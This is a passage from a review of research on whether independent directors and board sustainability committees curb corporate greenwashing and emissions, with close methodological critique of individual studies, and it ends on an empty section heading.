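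Differences between countries may matter more. In Taglialatela and colleagues' data, the simple correlation between independence and the gap is slightly negative, at −0.03. It becomes positive only after they control for country, industry, company size and other characteristics. American companies have far more independent boards than the sample average, and on this index they also tend to talk less than they act. A worldwide comparison that didn't control for such national differences would therefore tend to suggest that independent directors reduce greenwashing. How far this affects Yu and colleagues' result depends on how well their country-level factors, such as corruption, capture these differences.

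Ghitti and colleagues control for industry and year but not for lasting differences between companies. An oil company with a poor record and a polished image may recruit prominent outsiders to look respectable, which would produce their result even if the outsiders had no influence on its claims. The same company also appears in the data for up to five years, usually with much the same board. They do not mention adjusting their standard errors for this, so their results may look more certain than they are.

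Taglialatela and colleagues show how much such controls can change the result. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, the coefficient fell from 0.17 to 0.10, so about two fifths of the original association came from lasting differences between companies. The remainder was still statistically significant. In a further model that included the company's own gap in the previous two years, the coefficient was only 0.02 and barely significant, but this covers just one year's change. Because each year's gap carries over into the next, it implies a long-run effect of roughly 0.12, close to the 0.10 found by comparing companies with themselves.

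The researchers' expectations may also have influenced their findings. Yu and colleagues predicted that independence would reduce greenwashing and found that it did, as did Ma and Ahmad. Ghitti and colleagues, like Taglialatela and colleagues, predicted and found that it widened the gap. Only Iranda and Yuyetta published a main result that did not support their prediction. Researchers can reasonably calculate a gap in many ways, and they may choose one that agrees with their theory, or choose the theory after seeing the results, without intending to mislead.

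## Whether having a sustainability committee narrows the gap

The results for sustainability committees are more consistent than those for independent directors. In five studies, companies with a committee had a lower gap score than companies without one, either overall or on environmental matters. In one of the five, the score was lower on environmental matters but higher overall. In the largest study, however, a lower score probably means a wider gap between claims and performance at most companies.

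### A difference of 0.6 points

Gull and colleagues began with 40,051 observations from 47 countries. After they dropped observations with missing data and countries with fewer than 20 observations, 25,629 observations from 41 countries remained. The sample is concentrated in four countries. American companies supplied 42% of the observations and British, Canadian and Australian companies another 28%, probably because the databases cover those countries more fully.

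They estimated how the gap varied with having a committee, controlling for company size, profitability and ownership, board size and independence, and country, industry and year. This compares companies that have a committee with similar companies that do not, rather than the same company before and after it set one up.

Having a committee was associated with a fall of 0.006 in the gap. That is 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, or less than a twentieth of the gap's standard deviation of 13.3 points. In the same estimates, having about 30% fewer assets was associated with a fall of the same size, and having ten percentage points more independent directors on the board with a fall of roughly one point. Before the researchers controlled for other factors, the correlation between committees and the gap was −0.008, or practically zero.

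A difference this small is statistically significant only because the sample is so large. The confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 points, and it may be too narrow because the researchers, like Ghitti and colleagues, do not mention adjusting their standard errors for companies that appear in more than one year. If an adjustment doubled the standard errors, the main result would no longer be significant.

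### Closer together or further apart

The researchers also estimated the effect of a committee on the sum of the two scores, and this makes it possible to work out what lies behind the 0.6 points. Companies with a committee had a sum 8.2 points higher. If the sum rises by 8.2 and the difference falls by 0.6, disclosure must rise by 3.8 points and performance by 4.4. (The article describes the sum as divided by the logarithm of the company's assets, but the averages it reports fit the plain sum defined in its appendix.) For an otherwise average company, the scores would be roughly as follows:

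| | Without a committee | With a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure score | 29.8 | 33.6 |
| Performance score | 62.0 | 66.4 |
| Disclosure minus performance | −32.2 | −32.8 |

The company with a committee reports more and has a better rating, but its rating is also slightly further ahead of its reporting.

Gull and colleagues can still call this an improvement, because they define a higher score as more decoupling. But that definition conflicts with their description of the average company as understating its performance.

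The fall of 0.018 in the model for negative gaps would support the researchers only if they had dropped the minus sign first, which other results from the same model make very unlikely. For each unit of logged assets, the gap rose by 0.016 in the full sample and by 0.015 in the model for negative gaps. Nearly every company has a negative gap, so dropping the minus sign would have turned the rise into a fall. The researchers evidently kept the sign, so the negative gaps widened.

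The estimate for negative gaps is also three times the overall estimate, which is odd because the two models use nearly the same data. The models probably differ in some way that the article does not explain.

The model for positive gaps is the most relevant to greenwashing, but its evidence of a narrower gap is weak. The result is not significant at the 5% level, and if the gaps followed a bell curve, only about 190 of the 25,629 observations would be above zero.

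A better defence of the conclusion is that the two scales differ, so a company whose reporting matches its conduct might well have a gap of about −32, the sample average. Roughly half the companies would then overstate their performance relative to the others, and half would understate it. A fall of 0.6 points would move the overstaters closer to the average and the understaters further from it, and the two effects would roughly cancel out. To show that committees improve alignment, the researchers would need to find that the gaps at companies with a committee were closer to their peers' average, whether above or below it. They do not report such a test.

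Some of the understatement may be real. Pisano, Lepore and Nastari (2025), in *Evaluating the Influence of Board Characteristics on Environmental Decoupling*, found that European companies tend to underreport environmental data. If the understatement is real, a committee that lowers a typical company's score makes the company's reports less informative about what it has achieved.

### Where the association appears

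Gull and colleagues repeated the estimate for different groups of companies. In points on the 100-point scale, the results were:

| Group | Observations | Change in the gap with a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources | 1,442 | +1.8 |
| Other industries | 24,187 | −0.6 |
| ESG rating above average | 12,297 | −2.2 |
| Other companies | 13,332 | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Governance rating above average | 11,408 | −1.6 |
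| Other companies | 14,221 | −0.3 (not significant) |
| Developed countries | 23,402 | −0.5 |
| Emerging countries | 2,227 | −2.1 |

Researchers calculated the averages for the two rating splits within each industry, year and country. Splitting at the median instead gave almost the same results.

The sign reverses in natural resources, and the difference from other industries is statistically significant. The researchers expected this, arguing that companies under heavy public scrutiny may set up a committee for show. But the industry codes they used cover forestry, metal mining and quarrying, and leave out oil and gas extraction and most coal mining. The group would include a gold producer such as Evolution Mining but not an oil and gas producer such as Santos. The result is therefore weak evidence about polluting industries in general.

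In mining, a wider gap might even be a good sign, if the committee made managers publish accidents and spills. The estimate cannot distinguish this case from one in which the committee added pages of flattering material.

The results for highly rated companies appear to support the agency account, since committees seem to matter only where the company is already committed or the board is already strong. Gull and colleagues suggest that the other companies may have set up their committees as showpieces. However, they sorted companies by the Asset4 rating, which is also half of the gap, so a high rating automatically lowers the gap. A committee may also help a company get into the highly rated group. The governance rating has a similar problem because it is part of the overall rating. Highly rated companies are also probably the ones whose performance scores are already furthest ahead of their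 disclosure, so a fall of 2.2 points is hard to interpret as better alignment.

The gap fell further in emerging countries mainly because committees there were associated with less additional reporting. By the same arithmetic on the sum and the difference, companies with a committee had disclosure scores about 3.7 points higher in developed countries but only 2.4 points higher in emerging ones. Their performance scores were higher by nearly the same amount in both groups, about 4.2 points in developed countries and 4.5 in emerging ones.

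Gull and three other researchers studied environmental decoupling separately in 2024, using 11,801 observations from 37 countries between 2002 and 2019. Rennes School of Business' *Sustainability committee and environmental decoupling* reports that they again found less decoupling at companies with a committee, but this time the relationship did not depend on the quality of the company's governance or its industry.

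The change of measure may explain the difference. An environmental performance score should contain few or no points for good governance, so grouping companies by governance no longer partly groups them by the size of the gap itself. If that is the reason, the earlier finding that committees work only on strong boards came largely from how the researchers measured decoupling. Chance is another possibility, since the 2024 sample is less than half the size and so less likely to show differences between groups. It is hard to choose between these explanations because Rennes School of Business reports the direction of the main effect but not its size.

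### Large European companies

The STOXX 600 is an index of large, medium and small companies from 17 European countries. Erol and Çankaya (2023), in *The Impacts of Firm-Level and Country-Level Variables*, studied 326 of its members from 2009 to 2020, after excluding many others for missing data. Like Gull and colleagues, they measured the gap by subtracting a Refinitiv performance score from a Bloomberg disclosure score. They also adjusted for each company's sector average and calculated separate environmental, social and governance gaps.

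Companies with a sustainability committee had an overall gap 1.9 points lower than companies without one, about three times the difference in the 41-country study. Their environmental gap was 3.7 points lower, their social gap 3.3 points lower and their governance gap 2.0 points lower, although the evidence for the governance difference is weak. Independent directors had no such consistent pattern in the same data. A share of independent directors 10 percentage points higher was associated with an overall gap about 0.6 points lower but an environmental gap 0.4 points higher.

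If committees lowered the gap only because the rating awards points for having one, the governance gap should have fallen the most, since those points would count toward the governance score, but it fell the least. Points for having a committee are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, unless Bloomberg's governance score gives similar credit and offsets them. Points for environmental and social policies that a committee approves could still explain much of it.

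Erol and Çankaya may also have made a fairer comparison than Gull and colleagues. For every gap except the environmental one, their tests favoured a model that compares each company with itself over time. If their final estimates also do this, the results come from companies that gained or lost a committee during the period, and lasting differences between companies cannot explain them. Other changes still could, because a company may set up a committee in the same year that it hires a new sustainability director or changes its strategy.

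They removed statistically insignificant variables from their models one at a time, which tends to make the remaining results look more certain than they are. A lower figure is as ambiguous here as in Gull and colleagues' study.

### American companies

The one study that found a higher overall gap covers only American companies. In *Green or Blue?*, a doctoral thesis at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Qiu (2023) examined 2,759 listed companies from 2002 to 2021. Qiu measured decoupling as the difference between external actions (mainly disclosures and claims) and internal actions (policies and practices), using items from the Refinitiv database rather than comparing two ratings.

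Companies with a committee had more decoupling overall. They had less on environmental matters, because they took more internal as well as external action. On social and governance matters they made more claims without taking significantly more internal action, so they had more decoupling. Qiu calls this "bluewashing", the social counterpart of greenwashing.

The overall association was stronger at companies followed by more financial analysts, and weaker at companies where institutional investors held more of the shares. One interpretation is that analysts give a company an audience for its claims, while large shareholders have the votes and the motive to check them. Qiu did not observe either group's behaviour, so this is a guess.

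*Do Sustainability Committees Mitigate or Exacerbate ESG Decoupling?*, an article in *Business Strategy and the Environment*, reports the same findings for the same number of companies over the same years, so it should not count as separate evidence.

The conflict with the 41-country study is surprising because many of that study's companies were American. Differences in measurement probably explain much of it, because Qiu counts claims as well as disclosure. If Qiu's external actions also include having a committee, as Taglialatela and colleagues' communication index does, setting one up would automatically increase measured decoupling.

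Qiu also found that companies with better ESG performance were more likely to have a committee, as were those with larger and more independent boards. Some of the difference between companies with and without a committee therefore probably predates the committee.

*Do CSR Efforts Reduce Environmental Decoupling* covers large American companies in the S&P 500, with 2,489 observations from 2009 to 2022. Those with a committee had significantly less environmental decoupling, which agrees with Qiu. The paper also examines companies that train their staff in corporate responsibility. These companies underreported their environmental performance less but overreported it more, which shows why a single gap score can mislead. Both changes would occur if training simply led companies to report more, which a purely symbolic committee might also do.

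### How far the studies agree

| Study | Companies | Overall gap with a committee | Environmental gap with a committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull and colleagues | 41 countries | 0.6 points lower | Not measured separately |
| Rennes School of Business | 37 countries | Not measured | Lower |
| Erol and Çankaya | 326 European companies | 1.9 points lower | 3.7 points lower |
| Qiu | 2,759 American companies | Higher | Lower |
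| *Do CSR Efforts Reduce Environmental Decoupling* | S&P 500 | Not measured | Lower |

All four studies that measured the environmental gap found it smaller at companies with a committee. This is the firmest finding, and it held for two quite different ways of calculating the gap. The studies are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because the two international studies share a lead author and most of their years, the two American samples must overlap, and both Qiu and the European study took their data on companies' performance from Refinitiv.

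The agreement is also about a score that a committee could lower just by approving policies, since Refinitiv gives points for policies and Qiu counts them as internal actions. Cutting an inflated claim from a report may hardly change the score, which does not depend on whether the claim is true.

The studies therefore give little support to the idea that committees stop companies from exaggerating. Only the model for positive gaps included companies that scored higher on disclosure than on performance, and it probably had a couple of hundred observations. Researchers could test the idea more directly by comparing how often regulators or courts find environmental claims misleading at companies with and without a committee.

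## Whether committees change emissions or only reporting

Companies with a sustainability committee have smaller environmental gap scores, but these scores can't show whether a company has changed its reporting or its pollution. Researchers who measure reporting and emissions separately mostly find that companies with a committee report more, or better, on their greenhouse gases. Their results for emissions at these companies range from lower to higher.

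### Reporting

*The Sustainability committee and environmental disclosure* (Driss, Drobetz and colleagues, 2024) examines a large set of companies in 35 countries from 2010 to 2017. Companies with a committee published higher-quality information about their greenhouse gas emissions, even when the researchers tried to account for ways these companies already differed from those without one.

The association was stronger in countries whose environmental institutions were too weak to monitor company reports properly. A committee may partly substitute for a regulator, in which case it would add less where the regulator already requires full figures.

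Driss and colleagues conclude that committees are not a symbolic tool, but their evidence supports a narrower claim because they measured the quality of emissions data rather than emissions. Data quality is a better test than the quantity of reporting, since a company that only wanted to look good would have little reason to publish its emissions in more detail, but a committee can improve the data without changing emissions.

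Other results on reporting are less favourable. One group of researchers found that companies with an environmental committee were more likely to disclose their emissions, but the disclosures were more transparent only where committee members had relevant expertise. *Board gender diversity, environmental committee and greenhouse gas voluntary disclosures* (2020) found that environmental committees did not improve voluntary disclosure.

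De Montfort University's press release *Want your company to be more sustainable?* opens by claiming that companies with sustainability committees are more likely to achieve environmental goals. The research behind it covered what the university describes as 44,996 firms in 61 countries, and looked at how much they invested and whether they reported publicly on their CSR work. Better reporting does not necessarily mean better performance, since a company can report publicly on a goal it has missed.

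### Emissions in 35 countries

*Board Sustainability Committees, Climate Change Initiatives, Carbon Performance, and Market Value* (Orazalin, Ntim and Malagila, 2023) covers 592 non-financial companies in 35 countries from 2002 to 2019. Just over half of its 8,408 observations come from Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom. About 80% of the observations had a committee, so the comparison group without one is fairly small.

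They measured carbon performance as the natural logarithm of a company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions. They left out Scope 3, which covers suppliers and customers, because most companies lacked the data. They controlled for company size, profitability, debt, cash, investment in property and equipment, board features, sector, country and year. They also controlled for an index of 40 climate-related initiatives, scored from 0 to 100 against other companies in the sector.

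Orazalin and colleagues write in their abstract that a committee "does not seem to improve" carbon performance, which could mean that it has no effect. The publisher's press release on the study, *How do companies' climate change initiatives affect market value and greenhouse gas* (2023), instead links committees to higher emissions.

The main tables support the press release. Since the outcome is a logarithm, a coefficient converts into a percentage as follows:

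Difference in emissions = e^coefficient − 1

| Test | Coefficient for having a committee | Emissions with a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in the same year | 0.176 | 19% higher |
| Committee one year earlier | 0.110 | 12% higher |
| Committee two years earlier | 0.092 | 10% higher |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.134 | 14% higher |
| Heckman selection model | 0.940 | 156% higher |
| Dynamic model, including the previous year's emissions | 0.031 | 3% higher (not significant) |

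All but the last are statistically significant. Orazalin and colleagues describe the results of the last three tests as similar to their main ones, which is true of the climate initiatives but not of the committees.

The dynamic model is the most informative of the six because it accounts for each company's emissions the year before. It therefore comes closest to measuring whether companies with a committee increased or cut their emissions from where they started. There was no detectable difference between companies with and without a committee. The confidence interval runs from about 6% lower to 13% higher emissions, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

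Researchers use a two-stage model when the cause they are studying may itself depend on the outcome. They replace the suspect variable with a prediction based on other variables, called instruments. Orazalin and colleagues did this for the climate initiatives but entered the committee as an ordinary control, so the 14% from this model is open to the same doubts as the 19%. The Heckman estimate implies that companies with a committee emit about two and a half times as much as similar companies without one, which is too large a difference to be believable.

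The 19% comes from comparing different companies, and the controls are probably too coarse to make them comparable. They sort companies into only ten sectors, so a cement maker and a packaging company can both fall under "materials", though the cement maker emits far more for its size. If heavy emitters are more likely to set up committees, companies with committees will have higher emissions even if every committee works well.

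There is some evidence that companies that form sustainability committees differ from those that don't. In *The New Governance Role of Corporate Board*, Shen, Xu and Yu used shareholder documents from American companies in the S&P 1500 and found that companies with high regulatory risk on environmental and social matters were more likely to form a committee, as were companies with a strong reputation on those matters. In a simple comparison of companies with and without committees, the first group would tend to make committees look bad and the second would tend to make them look good.

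The estimates may also be less precise than reported. Each company appears about 14 times in the data, and Orazalin and colleagues do not mention adjusting their standard errors for this. If an adjustment doubled the standard errors, the same-year result would be barely significant and the two lagged results would not be significant.

The association also depends on the type of country. Orazalin and colleagues compared countries whose companies are run mainly for shareholders with those that give more weight to employees and other stakeholders. The shareholder group usually includes the United States and the United Kingdom. The model for this test measured committees a year earlier and left out the climate initiatives. Its overall coefficient was 0.177, but the coefficient was 0.236 lower in shareholder countries than in the others, which is enough to remove most or all of the association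 there. The researchers describe the association as stronger in stakeholder countries, which may understate the difference.

Companies with more climate initiatives emitted more than companies with fewer, by about 8% for every ten points on the index. But average emissions in the sample fell in several periods, including from 2015 onwards, while the average number of initiatives mostly increased. CTV News' *Corporate greenwashing can satisfy stakeholders without environmental results, study finds* wrongly reported that emissions "rose along with climate change initiatives".

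Investors appear to value companies with committees more highly. Tobin's q was 0.055 higher at these companies, or about 3% of the average. Investors also valued companies more highly when they had more climate initiatives and lower emissions. Committees didn't make the initiatives any more effective at reducing emissions. Orazalin and colleagues conclude that companies use both initiatives and committees to create a good impression, but acknowledge that initiatives may take time to work and that their conclusion may not always hold.

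Morrison, Adu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Board Sustainability Committees on Greenhouse Gas Performance*, also found that companies with more processes for managing greenhouse gases emitted more. The study used 15,876 observations from 22 European countries. Its main measures were executive pay and an index of how far boards integrate sustainability, so it did not directly test the effect of committees.

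### What directors say committees are for

Emissions statistics can't show why a company set up a committee. Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho (2013), whom Orazalin and colleagues cite for the view that committees are symbolic, combined statistics with interviews. They reasoned that if environmental governance were substantive, companies with more of it would perform better.

The study covered companies in environmentally sensitive industries from 2003 to 2008, to avoid the disruption caused by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that changed corporate governance. It measured performance by compliance with environmental regulations, pollution prevention, and capital spending on the environment, which averaged $150.1 million, or about 0.5% of a company's assets.

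Environmental governance mostly had no relation to any of the three, except that companies with environmental incentives appeared to do somewhat better at preventing pollution.

Interviews with directors helped explain this. They described environmental governance as a way to protect the company from damage to its reputation or trouble with regulators, and not necessarily to improve its environmental performance. This is fairly good evidence of their motives, since directors have little reason to play down their environmental ambitions.

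But if committees exist partly to keep companies out of trouble with regulators, companies that have them should comply better, and these companies did not. Perhaps the committees failed even at this narrower task. Companies with a history of violations may also have been more likely to set them up, in which case an average compliance record could be an improvement for them.

Directors who want to protect the company's reputation may still be a useful check on greenwashing, even if they have no interest in cutting emissions. Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho did not test this, because they measured only companies' actions and not their claims.

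Rodrigue's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Stakeholder perspectives on accounting information*, examined 197 observations of S&P 500 companies in environmentally sensitive industries. Companies with more environmental governance, such as an environmental committee, spent a larger share of their resources on environmental equipment. The 2013 paper also examined this kind of spending but found no such relation. With only 197 observations in the thesis, a modest change in the sample or model could explain the difference.

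Spending is also an ambiguous sign of good performance. A company may buy filters because its committee pressed for them or because a regulator ordered it to.

### Lower emissions, no change and higher emissions

Some researchers have found lower emissions at companies with a sustainability committee. In *Do Corporate Governance Mechanisms Help to Reduce Carbon Emissions?*, Cezanne, Del Lo and colleagues studied the carbon intensity (emissions relative to business size) of 305 listed companies in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan from 2015 to 2021. They concluded that a sustainability committee can help limit direct emissions, though the results differed between high-emission and low-emission sectors. They do not claim the same for indirect emissions, and they found that board independence had no significant effect.

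A committee has more influence over a company's direct emissions, from its own boilers, vehicles and furnaces, than over emissions from the power stations that supply it. But Cezanne and colleagues found the opposite of Orazalin and colleagues, who reported an association between committees and higher emissions. That association was concentrated in stakeholder countries, which usually include France, Germany and Japan, and was larger in 2016–2019 than in 2005–2015. Cezanne and colleagues studied nearly the same places and years, so neither geography nor timing can easily explain the disagreement.

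Researchers who compared listed companies in 45 countries between 2018 and 2021 also found a favourable result, though they used scores for emissions reduction rather than emissions themselves. Scores improved everywhere during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the researchers treat as a change that companies did not choose. Companies with a CSR committee scored higher than the others. Financial distress during the pandemic weakened the effect, but distressed companies with a committee still scored higher than companies without one.

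*Does the Establishment of Sustainability Committees Reduce Carbon Emissions?* found that setting up a committee did not significantly reduce emissions, based on 983 observations from Taiwan between 2015 and 2020. Some features of the committee's membership were associated with higher emissions.

*Exploring the Role of Sustainability Committees in Carbon Performance* (Permatasari, Rosyidah and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,033 observations from 2018 to 2023 in the ASEAN-5, which usually means Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Companies with a sustainability committee had worse carbon performance, mainly in environmentally sensitive industries. The result held across several methods of matching companies with a committee to similar companies without one.

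| Study | Companies | Outcome | With a committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orazalin and colleagues | 592 in 35 countries | Reported emissions | Higher, but no clear difference after allowing for the previous year's emissions |
| Cezanne and colleagues | 305 in four countries | Emissions intensity | Lower direct emissions |
| 45-country comparison | Listed companies | Emissions reduction score | Better score |
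| *Does the Establishment of Sustainability Committees Reduce Carbon Emissions?* | 983 observations in Taiwan | Emissions and reductions | No significant reduction |
| Permatasari and colleagues | 1,033 observations in the ASEAN-5 | Carbon performance | Worse |

### Totals, intensity and reduction scores

The two favourable results use emissions intensity and a reduction score, while the unfavourable ones mostly use reported emissions, and this difference could matter a lot. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical paint maker, increases its sales from €500 million to €600 million and its emissions from 100,000 to 110,000 tonnes. Its total emissions have risen by 10%, but its intensity has fallen by 8%, from 200 to 183 tonnes per million euros. If it has also adopted a reduction target, its score may improve before it cuts any emissions. Researchers using these three measures could therefore disagree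 about whether its new committee helped, even if each measured correctly.

However, intensity doesn't explain the split very well. Orazalin and colleagues repeated their analysis with emissions divided by total assets and report that their findings did not change, though they do not print the results. Their main model also controls for assets, so it compares companies of similar size. The choice of denominator could still matter, because sales can rise quickly with prices while assets do not.

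The reduction score better explains the 45-country result. The researchers who used it acknowledge that it is only a proxy. If it rewards policies and targets, as other ratings do, a higher score is weak evidence that companies with a committee emit less.

The choice between studying emission levels and studying changes probably explains more of the difference in results than the choice between totals and intensity. Suppose one steelmaker emits 1 million tonnes and sets up a committee, while a similar one emits 800,000 tonnes and doesn't. Three years later, the first emits 900,000 tonnes and the second still emits 800,000. A study of levels would find that the company with a committee emits 12.5% more, while a study of changes would find that only that company cut its emissions. The weaker link between emissions and earlier committees fits this explanation, as does the lack of a clear difference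 in the dynamic model, but both would also fit if heavy emitters set up committees that do nothing to cut emissions.

Orazalin and colleagues also ran a version of their analysis using yearly changes. They report that it supports their findings on market value, emissions and climate initiatives, but do not mention committees, the result that would have been most useful for this question.

A committee can change a company's reporting as well as its emissions. If Larkfield has left two small plants out of its figures and its new committee insists on including them, its reported emissions will rise although its actual emissions have not. More complete reporting could account for the whole 19% difference in the 35-country study if companies without a committee reported only 84% of their emissions and companies with one reported all of them.

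Permatasari and colleagues attribute the higher emissions at companies with a committee to greater transparency and a search for legitimacy. If transparency is the main reason, these companies' actual performance may be no worse than others', and "worse carbon performance" is a misleading name for the finding.

The 35-country data offer a rough test of this explanation. The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which makes companies pay for their carbon emissions, requires independent verification of direct emissions from the large plants it covers. Companies there should have less room to underreport, so a committee should add less to their reported total. But the link between committees and higher emissions was about the same in countries inside and outside the system. This counts somewhat against fuller reporting as the explanation, though the system covers only some plants, and a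 company's total also includes purchased electricity and plants abroad.

A cleaner test would compare the emissions companies report with independently verified data for each plant, before and after they set up a committee. If the reported figures rose towards the verified ones, the committee would have improved reporting, whereas a fall in the verified figures would mean that emissions had come down.

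### Greenwashing or honesty

A company that publishes its emissions in full, including the embarrassing ones, is doing the opposite of greenwashing, even if the extra disclosure worsens its gap score. Orazalin and colleagues, however, would regard a committee's effect as symbolic if it improved emissions reporting but left emissions unchanged, and they use "symbolic" and "greenwashing" almost interchangeably.

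*Symbolic or Substantive Action* (2026), a review of research on corporate climate pledges, separates intent (why the company acts), effort (how deeply it changes its operations) and results (whether its environmental performance improves). A committee that improved only the reporting would fail on results and probably on effort. Its intent could range from sincerely wanting to inform investors to wanting to keep regulators away, but emissions would be the same either way.

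Most of the evidence concerns results, and researchers have often inferred intent from it. Orazalin and colleagues found higher emissions and higher market values, and inferred that companies set up committees to impress stakeholders. The same pattern would appear if heavy emitters set up committees in good faith and investors expected the committees to work eventually. The interviews by Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho are better evidence of intent, and they suggest the motive is self-protection rather than a sincere attempt to cut emissions or an attempt to deceive.

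Investors in the 35-country sample marked down companies with high reported emissions even as they valued committees, so they were not simply fooled. The premium for a committee would be a sign of greenwashing if investors paid it because they expected emissions cuts that the directors did not intend to make, but it would be reasonable if they paid it for more reliable figures or a lower risk of fines.

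A company that improves its reporting without cutting emissions may still be greenwashing, depending on what else it claims. If Larkfield adds the two missing plants to its emissions table and drops a line about its "shrinking footprint", its committee has made its reporting more honest but has not reduced its emissions. If it keeps the line, the report is still greenwashing, even though the table is accurate. Emissions totals, intensities and scores are the same in both cases, so researchers would have to read the company's claims to tell them apart.

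## Which committee members, mandates and incentives matter

Most studies so far record only whether a company has a sustainability committee, so a committee of two that meets once a year counts the same as one of six that meets every month. If only some committees curb greenwashing, studies that lump them all together will produce small and inconsistent results. Several teams have therefore looked at who sits on the committees and how they operate.

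The most detailed results on carbon come from *CSR Governance Committee and Carbon Emission Performance* (Meqbel, Alta'any and colleagues, 2025), which studied large and medium-sized non-financial companies around the world from 2010 to 2020. The study used Refinitiv's carbon emissions score, which runs from 0 for a company that makes no effort to cut emissions to 100 for one that is fully committed. The score reflects effort rather than tonnes emitted, and energy companies and producers of basic materials, which emit a great deal, had some of the highest scores in the sample.

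The median committee had four members, all independent, and met four times a year. Allowing for company size, profitability, board features, country, industry and year, the differences in the score were:

| Difference between companies | Difference in the score |
|---|---|
| Having a committee | +12.1 points |
| Independent chair | +3.2 points |
| One more member | +0.8 points |
| One more meeting a year | +0.5 points |
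| Ten percentage points more independent members | +0.3 points (not significant) |

On these figures, a company that replaced an executive chair with an independent one, added a member and held an extra meeting would gain about 4.5 points, compared with 12 for having a committee at all. Either a mediocre committee brings most of the benefit of a strong one, or much of the 12-point difference reflects the kind of company that sets up a committee. Meqbel and colleagues report similar results from two methods meant to correct for such differences, but their main estimates compare different companies rather than the same company over time.

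### Size and meetings

A larger committee has more knowledge and outside contacts, and its members can divide up the reading and site visits. But it is harder to coordinate, and each member can leave the work to the others. Meqbel and colleagues review several studies that linked larger committees to better social or environmental performance, as well as a 2017 study by Eberhardt-Toth that found worse social performance at companies with larger committees.

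Their own estimate shows only a small advantage for larger committees. Doubling the median committee from four members to eight would add about three points, and few committees are that big.

More meetings give directors more time and let them act sooner. If Larkfield, the hypothetical paint maker, plans to launch a "low-carbon" range in May and its committee next meets in June, the committee cannot comment until the advertisements are out. But managers can fill the extra meetings with routine reports, and a board can spread the same agenda over more meetings. The gain of half a point per meeting is only just statistically significant.

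Causation could run the other way. A spill or a lawsuit probably makes a committee meet more often, which would make frequent meetings look less effective than they are. An ambitious new climate plan would also lead to more meetings, but would make them look more effective.

### Independent members

An independent committee member has less reason than an insider to defend the managers' figures, but also less knowledge to question them with. The evidence leans towards independent members, but it is not strong.

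Caccialanza, Cotugno and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Sustainability*, examined 16,505 observations of 2,202 listed non-financial companies in 11 G20 countries from 2010 to 2021. Companies whose committees had a larger share of independent members had higher Refinitiv environmental and social scores. These scores exclude the governance score, so points for board independence should not produce this result directly, though policies that the committee approves could still do so.

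Gull and colleagues, in the 2022 study of 41 countries, also linked more independent committees to a lower gap score, but the size of the effect is unclear. They report a coefficient of −0.002 for the share of independent members by itself, and one that rounds to zero when they include the committee's other features. The first figure may be a misprint, because given the sample size and the spread of the data, its reported significance fits an estimate of about −0.0002 per percentage point. On that estimate, a share of independent members ten percentage points higher would go with a gap score only 0.2 points lower on the 100-point scale. The researchers' loose definition of independence also makes the comparison less clear.

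Meqbel and colleagues found no clear effect of committee independence on the emissions score, and their estimate is precise enough to rule out a large one. Moving from a half-independent committee to a fully independent one would change the score by between −1 and +4 points.

One reason for the weak results may be that half the committees in their sample were already fully independent. Another is that members who are not independent may be useful. Caccialanza and colleagues found fewer ESG controversies at companies whose chief financial officer sat on the committee, although they had expected that executives might pull the discussion towards short-term financial concerns. A finance chief is used to audited figures and can say what a promise would cost, which might stop the company from making some promises. Cautious companies may also be more likely both to put the finance chief on the committee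 and to avoid controversies.

This finding is hard to combine with the one on independence, because giving the finance chief a seat on a committee of four limits the independent share to 75%. A board would have to decide which it wants more, and the study doesn't compare the two directly.

### Who chairs the committee

The chair sets the agenda, runs the meetings and decides what to pass on to the board, so the chair's independence could matter more than any other member's. The results of Meqbel and colleagues fit this, but 86% of the chairs in their sample were independent, so they were in effect comparing these committees with the remaining one in seven or so.

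By contrast, *Sustainability-Focused or Unfocused CSR Committees* (Pirazzi Maffiola, Correggi and colleagues, 2026) found that, among committees that dealt only with sustainability, having an executive as chair was associated with better environmental performance. So was having a chair who had served longer. The study used 634 observations of 100 industrial companies listed in Milan between 2003 and 2022. The researchers argue that an executive knows how the company works and can push an expensive investment through several departments.

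The Italian sample is much smaller and covers one country, so it cannot overturn the international result. Both results could also be true if an independent chair is better placed to object and an executive chair to get equipment bought. Companies that let an executive run the committee may also already have had management committed to sustainability.

Both teams measured environmental performance but not the accuracy of the company's claims, a distinction that matters a great deal for greenwashing. An executive chair may help to cut Larkfield's solvent emissions, but would be reviewing the work of colleagues, and perhaps some of their own, when checking the draft sustainability report. An independent chair therefore seems the safer choice for that task, though nobody has tested this.

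### Expertise

Directors need some technical knowledge to notice that a company has changed its target's baseline year or left a joint venture out of its reported emissions, but expertise is among the least studied features of these committees. One team mentioned earlier found more transparent emissions disclosure only where committee members had relevant expertise. In Taiwan, some features of a committee's membership were associated with higher emissions.

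The large international studies mostly rely on databases that list directors' names, roles and dates of appointment. Gull and colleagues write that sustainability experts make up most sustainability committees, but they did not measure this. They used length of service instead, arguing that directors learn the company's practices over time. Length of service is a poor substitute for expertise, because a director can serve for eight years without learning to read an emissions inventory.

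### Focused and shared mandates

Some boards give sustainability its own committee, while others add it to the duties of an existing one, such as the risk or audit committee. Pirazzi Maffiola and colleagues call the first kind focused and the second unfocused, and found that only focused committees were associated with better environmental performance. They argue that a shared mandate splits the members' time and makes the committee less likely to include people who understand the subject. Environmental projects are technical and expensive, so they suffer more than most when directors are short of time.

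They suggest this could explain why Abdullah and colleagues found no significant link between committees and environmental performance in Britain in 2024. It might also help explain the tiny effect in the 41-country study, which counted many kinds of committee. If only focused committees make a difference, an average over all kinds will understate their effect.

The link between separate committees and better performance may reflect selection. A board probably creates a separate committee because it has more environmental business to deal with or takes that business more seriously, and either would be associated with better performance even if the committee had no effect.

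Sharing directors between the audit and sustainability committees may also help when the aim is to check claims. An audit committee already deals with the people who verify the company's figures. If its members also oversee the sustainability report, they can ask the auditors why the report's energy figure doesn't match the energy bills in the accounts. With separate directors, each committee could assume that the other had asked. The Italian study didn't test this, because it measured performance.

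### Opposite results on size and length of service

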